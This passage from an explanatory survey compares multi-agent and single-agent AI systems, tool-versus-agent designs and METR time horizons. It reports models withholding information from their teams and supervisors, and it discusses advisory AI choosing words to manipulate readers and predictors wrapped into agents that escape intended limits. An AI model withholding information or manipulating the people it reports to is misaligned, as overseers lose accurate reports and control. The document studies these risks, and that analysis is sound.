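| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

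A coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Independent agents lowered success on PlanCraft from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. Peer-to-peer teams did best on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all the benchmarks and arrangements.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. A single agent investigating a merger searched the news, then company filings, then other sources one at a time, and never covered enough of them. With a coordinator, one agent covered the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, without having to wait for each other.

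In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team given the same task assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up much of the budget.

More agents also leave less room for each one to think. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning and response per task, and a hybrid team averaged 44.3. If both have 4,800 tokens, the single agent can spend about 670 on each turn and the team about 110. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for *n* agents:

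*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

Extrapolating from smaller teams gives 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn, or roughly a sentence. This shows why adding agents without increasing the token budget eventually stops helping.

Finding the shop's fault resembles the financial task because agents can check the payment company, the database and the configuration separately. Repairing it is more like PlanCraft because the edit must come before the restart, and the restart before the test order.

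### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. When one agent already solves most tasks, it leaves few failures for the others to fix, but their messages add as much overhead as before.

The figure comes from a statistical model of all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

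0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent. The rule gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of language model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the −0.236 is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The single agent's success rate is still a significant predictor by itself. This may only mean that every kind of system does better on easier tasks, though Kim and colleagues think it confirms the threshold. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a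 universal scaling principle". One exception is that peer-to-peer teams outperformed single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

The full statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variance in success rates when tested on configurations left out of the fitting. A version using only the language model's general ability, the number of kinds of tool call available and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations left out, though these came from the same six benchmarks. For a new kind of task, such as the shop's, it would be safer to try both a single agent and a team on a few old incidents.

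### How errors spread

Teams also differ in how well they catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that, compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, peer-to-peer teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. The step that combined the independent agents' reports did not compare them, so one agent's mistake passed unchecked into the result. A coordinator could notice that one agent reported a healthy database while another listed failed orders, and ask for a second look.

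These factors are estimates of the extra work visible in the records of the runs. Independent agents failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2 rather than 17. Agents under a coordinator failed 53.7 per cent.

Coordinators were especially good at catching when facts that an agent had already established were omitted. The rate of such omissions was 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents and 8.3 per cent with a coordinator. Hybrid teams introduced coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under a coordinator alone.

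### A taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways these systems fail. Six experts read about 150 run records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent.

| Category | Kinds of failure | Share |
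|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), ignoring an assigned role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Includes drifting off the task, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent and withholding information | 32.3% |
| Verification | Includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result | 23.5% |

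The 32.3 per cent comes from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents the figures as its own, although its design figures are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues. The 23.5 per cent is what remains after subtracting the other two categories from 100. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites 41.8, 36.9 and 21.3 per cent for the three categories, from an earlier version of the study by Cemri and colleagues.

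In one record, an agent with access to a phone knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Changing the design can prevent some failures. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, an agent playing the product chief sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent.

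Many of these failures can also happen to an agent working alone. The shop's agent could repeat a restart or stop too early without any other agents involved, so the 44.2 per cent doesn't measure the harm done by coordination. To measure that, researchers would have to label single agents' runs on the same tasks in the same way. The language models are also old, mostly GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

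More capable language models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent, although both had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing helped.

In each system that Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes additional failures that arise when agents act for different people and keep private information. For example, the shop's agent might never discover that the accounting firm's agent can read scanned receipts.

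### Equal budgets and larger groups

Teams often use more tokens than single agents, so a fair comparison has to limit both equally. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens used for reasoning before the final answer. The agents answered questions that require several facts in succession. The table gives average accuracy over four language models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next. In the debate team, two agents answer and then criticize each other.

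| Maximum thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

No system could reason usefully within 100 tokens. With larger budgets, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The debate team nearly matched it at the largest budget, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it did slightly better on the harder questions.

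A team and a single agent given the same limit may use different amounts of it. In one comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but answered 337 of 1,175 questions correctly, compared with the single agent's 389. The team got 72 questions right that the single agent missed, typically after considering more possible answers. But it missed 124 that the single agent got right, often because it drifted from the question.

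Tran and Kiela then corrupted the text that one language model had to work from. The single agent was still ahead when 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced at random, but the sequential team was clearly better when 70 per cent were replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team an advantage. A long log is therefore a weaker reason to use several agents than a badly corrupted one. But the tests involved no tool calls, so they don't show whether a team would be better at investigating the shop's servers.

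Even without a fixed budget, adding agents can stop helping. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents that discussed a question for three rounds, with each agent reading everything said so far. With language models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the group grew. With models a tenth of that size, groups did not reliably outperform a single agent.

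Longer conversations could explain the decline, so the researchers added meaningless filler to make the text the same length for every group size. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 with four, then fell to 64.7 with eight. But each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the fall is a difference of four answers out of 51, which could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-70B's fall of 27.5 percentage points on logical reasoning, between one agent and eight, is more convincing.

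### A shared workspace for 128 agents

In Li and colleagues' discussions, each new agent gives all the others more to read. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, try to avoid this with ScaleMAS, a system published in October. Its agents have the same instructions and no assigned roles. They never address each other, and communicate only through a common store. In the shop, it might work like this:

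1. One agent finds that all five database connections are busy and publishes a short message about it.
2. Another agent searches the store for "connection limit" and finds that message.
3. It looks through the day's changes, finds the lowered cap, and publishes a second message that refers to the first. It has to state what the first message contributed, or the system rejects the new one.
4. A third agent finds the second message, follows the reference back to the first, and has the whole diagnosis.

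A search returns only a fixed number of messages, however many the store contains. The ranking adds a score for how well a message matches the search to a weight *s* for how much other agents have relied on it. Each new message that refers to an earlier one changes the earlier one's weight to

*s* + α(1 − *s*),

where α is a fraction that the designers choose, and all weights shrink gradually over time. If α were 0.5, two references in quick succession would raise a message's weight from 0 to 0.5 and then to about 0.75. Without these weights, accuracy on web research with eight agents fell from 60.0 to 40.8 per cent. Information can evidently be in the store and still be lost to the agents who need it.

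Part of the system's advantage comes simply from keeping notes. Four agents using Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, answered 38.0 per cent of the web research questions without a message store, 46.8 per cent when each agent could read only its own messages, and 55.1 per cent when they could read each other's. On another test, seven healthy agents scored 19.4 per cent whether or not an eighth was failing at every step.

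Qi and colleagues increased the group to 128 agents on two benchmarks, again with Qwen3.5-9B. On mathematical proofs, success levelled off just below 60 per cent after 16 agents. On a search for contradictions planted in software manuals, success rose each time the number of agents doubled and reached 50.9 per cent at 128, while two rival systems never exceeded 7 per cent. Qi and colleagues built this second benchmark themselves to reward combining scattered information. It does not penalize false reports, so larger groups may score higher partly because they report more. The result shows that 128 agents can work together usefully on a task that suits them, but not that most tasks benefit from so many.

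Agents might also communicate in ways that nobody designed, for example by leaving notes for each other in files that they can all edit.

### How much comes from extra compute

Developers have reported better results from multi-agent systems than most of these experiments would suggest. Anthropic described one such system for research in 2025. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic itself attributed much of the apparent advantage to additional computing. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. This comparison does not show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

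Large coding projects that developers ran with many parallel agents in 2026 raise the same question. A finished program proves that a team can do the work, but finding out whether dividing the work helped requires a comparison with a single agent on an equal budget. The controlled evidence on coding is mixed. All four of Kim and colleagues' arrangements did slightly worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two language models working together did worse than one alone. Four ScaleMAS agents matched eight independent agents on SWE-bench Verified with about half the tokens, but that comparison did not include a single agent with the budget of four.

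Even Kim and colleagues may not have fully separated the effect of teamwork from that of compute. They report matching the total number of reasoning tokens, but also that hybrid teams had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. These figures can't refer to the same tokens, because hybrid teams and single agents had nearly the same success rate (45.2 and 46.6 per cent). If the teams used more tokens, some of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra compute, and their losses on other tasks look worse.

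Extra compute can still be worth paying for when time matters. Suppose the shop loses £200 a minute while checkout is down. If three agents find the lowered cap in five minutes and one agent would have taken ten, the shop saves £1,000, probably far more than the extra tokens cost. Only one agent should then make the repair, because three agents editing the same configuration could undo each other's changes.

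## Whether a set of narrow tools can do an agent's work

The shop could also do without agents. Narrow tools can read a log, query the payment company's status page, list the day's changes and edit a setting, and an engineer could run them in any order she chose. Repairs would take longer at night, but nothing in the shop would change unless a person decided to change it. Since at least 2012, people have argued about whether AI in general should work this way, mostly with much more powerful systems in mind.

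### Advice without action

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed a charity that worked on the dangers of future AI and criticized it for assuming that a very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Such a tool could contain more knowledge of every subject than any person has and still be a narrow tool in the sense used here, because it responds only when called.

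The proposal assumes that programmers can separate calculation from execution, which Karnofsky thought was true of most or all modern software. Some people had objected that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could report which data it needed and why, and that people could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved harmless. (This would already make the tool a little more like an agent.)

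The proposal also assumes that people can judge the advice. Yudkowsky (2012) disputes this in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, and he had the stronger case. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could require explanations that people find convincing, but the program would then choose its words for their effect on the reader.

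Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, has an answer to the last problem. Designers can score a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, and leave out of the score whether anybody will. In symbols, the program should maximize

E[*U* | *a* is carried out], not E[*U* | *a* is recommended],

where *U* measures how good the result is and *a* is the plan. Only the second quantity rewards a program for manipulating its reader. This doesn't help the biologists check the protein, though. The shop is luckier, because an engineer can look up the cap and place a test order.

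### The case for letting AI act

Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software already acts without asking. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mix, because consulting a person would cost more than it was worth. Gwern Branwen develops this into an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, using Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

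1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a tool takes ten minutes to find the lowered cap and the engineer takes another ten to read the report and make the change. Even an infinitely fast tool would only halve the total time. As tools get faster, the engineer's share of that time grows, and so does the gain from removing her. People can also add errors. Branwen reports that in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

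Branwen's more original argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to learn from. Suppose the shop wants to know how many requests per second it can handle with a cap of 5, and the answer is between 0 and 1,024. A fixed list of tests needs 1,023 entries to find the limit to the nearest request. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can try 512 first, then 256 or 768, and finish in ten tests.

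He adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The shop can't buy the best possible agent, and a real one may restart servers when it should leave them alone.

Many of Branwen's examples also fall short of agency in the world. He counts it as an action when a network gives more weight to one part of its input, or when a training program picks the next example. But a translation program that weights its input this way still returns a translation and stops. The search for the shop's limit needs only a few lines of ordinary code.

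Even when a system has to explore in order to learn, it may not need to explore once it is trained. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself, yet its trained network could suggest moves to a human player. Branwen's argument is strongest when exploration is the job itself. Nobody can train in advance on tonight's configuration change, so whoever investigates the checkout has to decide what to look at next.

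### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Throughout his report, he treats a system's learning and its use as separate. Developing a new service is itself a task that AI can increasingly automate, so the collection could eventually cover everything a general agent could do.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it receives a text, returns a text and plans nothing beyond that. He expects competition to keep such services narrow, because abilities that a task doesn't need cost money. A racing car that had to carry a busload of passengers would be slower.

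He argues against the need for a single agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. He does not claim that narrow tools are enough, since his services include bounded agents such as self-driving cars.

Narrow services are weakest at work that crosses the boundaries between them. A log reader, a status checker and a configuration editor won't restore the checkout unless something combines their results. Drexler accepts this, and his proposal includes services that coordinate other services. He also concedes that coupled services might unexpectedly begin to behave like an agent, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

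### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to keep any agency out of the most capable component. They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the available data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They describe agency as depending on intelligence, the range of actions available, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but a very small range of actions and no preference among outcomes.

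It would also avoid settling on a single theory. Each theory *T* gets a weight that depends on its length *L*(*T*) in bits and on how well it predicts the data *D*:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2^(−*L*(*T*)) × P(*D* | *T*).

The system then averages the theories' predictions using these weights. Suppose the shop's agent wants to retry every failed payment, and there are two theories about the timeouts (all the numbers are invented).

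- On theory A, the timeouts happened before the customers were charged. The log has a probability of 0.4 if this is true, and a retry would do harm with a probability of 1 per cent.
- On theory B, they happened afterwards, so a retry would probably charge customers twice. The log has a probability of 0.2 if this is true, the chance of harm is 90 per cent, and the theory takes one more bit to state.

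The extra bit halves theory B's weight, so the weights are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.1, or 80 to 20 per cent. The overall probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at 0.01. If the shop blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, only the system that averages over both theories blocks the retry.

Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail of this kind for agents. Scientist AI is still a research plan. Averaging over every theory is impossible in practice, and the approximations they favour have so far worked only with short theories in particular domains.

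### A predictor in a loop

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a more fundamental objection. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software do it, and feed back the results. In the shop, a short program could run this loop.

1. List the permitted actions, such as restarting the service or restoring the cap.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely it is that checkout will be working at midnight if the program takes that action now.
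3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the history and go back to the first step.

In the notation used earlier for an agent's policy, the program chooses

*a*ₜ = argmaxₐ P̂(*g* | *h*ₜ, *a*),

where *g* is the goal, *h*ₜ the history and P̂ the predictor's estimate. If a restart fails to help, the history changes, the estimates change with it, and the program tries something else. It therefore meets the working definition of an agent. (Asking about midnight matters. As the theorem on agents that look one step ahead would suggest, a program that asked only about the next minute could keep restarting the service.)

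No single part of this system is an agent. The predictor has no goal, and the code that picks the largest number contains no information about databases. They form an agent only because of how they are combined. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from executing, but that separation also means anyone who has the calculating part can add the executing part in an afternoon.

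The non-agentic design still has an advantage, because the goal in the program above is written in a line that an engineer can read, change or delete. A system that acquired preferences in training may store them in its weights, where they are much harder to find. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose technical safeguards against turning Scientist AI into an agent. They also call for laws and treaties, since no property of the predictor can control what people connect to it.

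People can also complete the feedback loop between a tool and the world. Branwen notes that when thousands of drivers follow Google Maps, they change the traffic that it measures next. But this loop alone doesn't make the software an agent, because each driver chooses her own destination and the software has no goal for the city's traffic as a whole.

### Is a coordinated collection an agent?

Whether a collection of services is an agent depends mainly on what decides which service runs next.

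| What chooses the next service | What the collection is |
|---|---|
| Code written in advance | A workflow |
| An engineer | A set of tools, with a person as the agent |
| A program that compares results with a goal | An agent built from narrow tools |
| Many customers, each with a separate job | A market with no goal of its own |

Drexler argues that treating a set of services as one agent ignores that a client can consult either a service or its competitor. He adds that services with fixed behaviour can't negotiate to pursue a shared aim. Both points hold for the market in the last row, but they are weaker when one coordinator has the goal "restore checkout" and calls every other service. The shop's agent worked much like this from the beginning.

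Building the system from separate parts has benefits even if we call the whole collection an agent. The shop can still test the configuration editor by itself, use a competing service to critique the coordinator's plan, and deny the coordinator access to refunds.

### Workflows and agents on the same tasks

In 2024, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues showed that a fixed sequence of steps could compete with an agent. Their system, Agentless, repaired software by locating the faulty code, generating several possible corrections, and testing them. It used a language model for much of this but never let the model choose the next step. On a standard set of 300 problems, Agentless did better than the open-source agents of the time, at low cost. Language models have since become much better at choosing their own steps, so this result is a poor guide to which design would do better today.

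Some tests from 2026 still favour fixed steps. On SRE-Marathon, the workflow-like Keep-agent and even the runbook outscored a ReAct loop, though mostly by locating faults better, not by repairing them better. Investigating step by step also helped little on the easier incidents that Riddell and colleagues used, but the prepared alerts already contained part of the investigation.

ARC-AGI-3 is at the other extreme, because nobody could write a useful sequence of steps for one of its games without studying the game first.

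These comparisons favour a narrow tool or a workflow when the input already contains the decisive facts, the steps are the same each time, and a simple rule can check the result, as in matching payments with orders. The case is stronger if the job recurs often, because the reasoning can be done once and the result reused, as with the planning heuristics that an agent writes in *LeanPlan*.

A workflow's cost is also easier to predict, since its programmer can limit the number of steps in advance. An agent can have a spending limit too, but it may reach it before finishing the job.

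The shop doesn't have to use the same design for every case. Suppose a workflow costs 5p per incident and resolves 80 incidents out of 100, while an agent costs £2 per incident. Giving all 100 to the agent costs £200. Running the workflow first and giving the agent only the 20 failures costs £5 + £40 = £45. These figures are invented. The saving depends on reliably detecting when the workflow has failed.

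### Writing down why an agent is needed

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that a team should have to justify an agent before building one. Its Agency Justification Record, published in July, has six criteria, and a job that suits an agent meets most of them. Two of the shop's jobs might compare like this.

| Criterion | Match payments with orders every night | Restore a broken checkout |
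|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps in advance | No | Yes |
| The information is unstructured or ambiguous | No, both lists are tables | Yes, error logs and engineers' notes |
| The job involves acting across several systems | No, it only compares two lists | Yes |
| Somebody can check progress | Yes, by comparing totals | Yes, with test orders |
| The team can limit the harm | Yes | Yes, with saved settings and approvals |
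| The team has set a measurable advantage that would justify an agent | No gain expected | Yes, for example half the average downtime over 20 incidents |

Arora and colleagues reject an agent for reviewing code for the same four reasons that apply to the nightly job here, and recommend a language model with a suitable prompt instead. They accept an agent for coordinating hospital discharges if it reduces delays and medication errors by at least 20 per cent over 90 cases. The team has to choose the threshold in advance, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was enough.

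Some conditions rule out an agent however many criteria it meets, such as a fixed workflow that already does the job adequately, results that nobody can verify, and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. The last condition is better read as applying to particular actions than to the whole job. It seems to exclude the hospital agent, since a wrong medication could kill a patient, but Arora and colleagues forbid the agent to sign discharge orders or send instructions to patients. They developed the record with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

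For agents that pass, actions are divided into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the second group, the agent acts as what Karnofsky calls a tool, making a recommendation and leaving the decision to a person. The shop's agent might be able to read any log, propose a restart and wait for the engineer's answer, and have no way to issue a refund.

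## How current systems compare

The table compares seven systems on the five capabilities and on their range of tasks. "Yes" means a system has the capability throughout its range. "Partly" means the system has the capability only some of the time, or needs a person to supply the rest.

| System | World model | Planning | Diagnosis | Repair | Delegation | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
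| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No | One temperature |
| Rule-based repair script | No | No | No | Partly | No | One kind of alarm |
| Classical planner | Yes, hand-written | Yes | No | No | No | Any task that somebody has described formally |
| NASA's Remote Agent | Yes, hand-written | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One spacecraft |
| Chatbot without actions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Most subjects, but only advice |
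| Coding agent, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some can | Much of the work done on a computer |
| Multi-agent system, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, often badly | The same, but best on jobs that divide |

Several of these cells are open to dispute. Conant and Ashby would credit the thermostat with a world model because it regulates the room well, but nobody could use its rule to predict what the heater does. The thermostat also brings a cold room back to 20 degrees, but this is ordinary control rather than repair because nothing was broken. The repair script gets "partly" because its restarts help only briefly.

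The classical planner's list of actions is a world model even in the strict sense, although an engineer wrote it. Remote Agent's marks for diagnosis and repair apply only to the hardware described in its hand-written models. Its planner passed schedules to its executive, but this was not delegation because both were parts of one system.

The chatbot gets "partly" for its world model because language models can often predict what an action will do but often get it wrong. Some language models can solve about as many formal planning tasks as a leading classical planner, but they also return invalid plans. A chatbot can diagnose the shop's fault if an engineer pastes in the day's changes, but it can't look for them itself.

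The coding agent's world model is hard to rate because GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. Its planning is rated "partly" because agents often keep following a plan that no longer fits. For diagnosis and repair, Claude Code handled most single faults on SREGym, but every method repaired hardly any of the sixty faults on SRE-Marathon. Some coding agents delegate readily, while others never do. A multi-agent system delegates by design, but its other ratings are no higher than the coding agent's because teams did no better than single agents on average in the study by Kim and colleagues.

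Remote Agent has more marks than the coding agent, but it could not have corrected a spelling mistake on the shop's website. The coding agent has less reliable versions of the same capabilities, but can apply them to jobs nobody described to it beforehand.

### Time horizons

Scores for separate capabilities do not show how often a system finishes a whole job, because one weak capability can spoil the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes performance on whole tasks with a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

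1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
2. The AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table gives values that Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with METR's figure from May 2026 added at the end.

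| Language model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours |

The last two values are much less certain than the others. METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it completes to place the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few left to measure the limit of its ability. Lee gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval spans about fifteen months of progress.

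Claude Mythos Preview went further towards the end of the scale, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR also cautions that measurements around 16 hours are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

### Half the time is not most of the time

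A shop would want its agent to succeed more often than every other time. METR also publishes 80 per cent time horizons, which are far shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. (The 50 per cent figure differs from the one in the table because METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 language models on a larger set of tasks.)

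Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's 95 per cent time horizon would be just under 4 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 per cent time horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of the headline figure.

When the Mythos result came out, Gary Marcus's main objection was about reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50 per cent a low bar and points out that there are no data for 95 or 99 per cent. The 4 minutes calculated above is no substitute for those data, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve, but it shows how quickly the time horizon could shrink as the required reliability rises. How much this matters depends on whether the agent's work can be checked. An agent that repairs half the shop's incidents is useful if a test order shows which repairs worked.

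### How far to trust the scale

The rate of progress is more certain than any single time horizon. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks have few successful human attempts and others have only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 12 hours could become 5 or 28. Taking failed human attempts into account raised time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

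Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating how long tasks take people to how difficult they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range, which makes the later gains more impressive by comparison.

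The tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that METR itself acknowledges and Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. The shop's incident has all the features these tasks lack. Other engineers may change the configuration during the repair, restarts use up customers' patience, and a careless retry can charge somebody twice. The benchmark does measure whether agents can finish long pieces of software work, though the result may not carry over to messier jobs. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers.

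Zhu and Cai stress that the human working time in a time horizon is a proxy for the difficulty of a task. It doesn't measure how long an agent can safely work alone, so a time horizon of 16 hours is no reason for the shop's engineer to leave the agent unattended overnight.

METR has since changed the test in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks should help to separate the strongest systems, but METR had to estimate how long people would need to complete them, so the top of the new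 scale has the same uncertainty that ErnestScribbler describes.

### Using a computer and doing a job

Agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard could do work for which nobody has written a dedicated interface. Benchmarks such as OSWorld test this ability by giving an agent a desktop computer and checking the computer's final state. Zhu and Cai report that the best agent in the original OSWorld study completed fewer than 12.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. Developers have since reported large gains, so these figures are an early baseline and a poor guide to how agents perform in 2026.

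Scores on long computer tasks also depend on whether the test gives partial credit. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each one. It would earn 90 per cent of the available credit on average, but complete the whole task only 35 per cent of the time. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a customer who needs all ten requirements met will care more about the completion rate.

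A similar gap appears when an agent repeats the same task. Zhu and Cai cite results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, in which agents that sometimes succeed can be much less reliable when they have to succeed every time. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each of eight independent attempts would succeed on all eight only 17 per cent of the time.

For paid work, a more direct test is to give agents an employee's tasks and judge the results as an employer would. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six language models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. The test covers only one employer, whose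 work is specialized, and output below an employee's standard may still save the employee time. But the result shows that a system can lead on benchmarks without being ready to replace the person who does the job.

### Engineering and judgement in research

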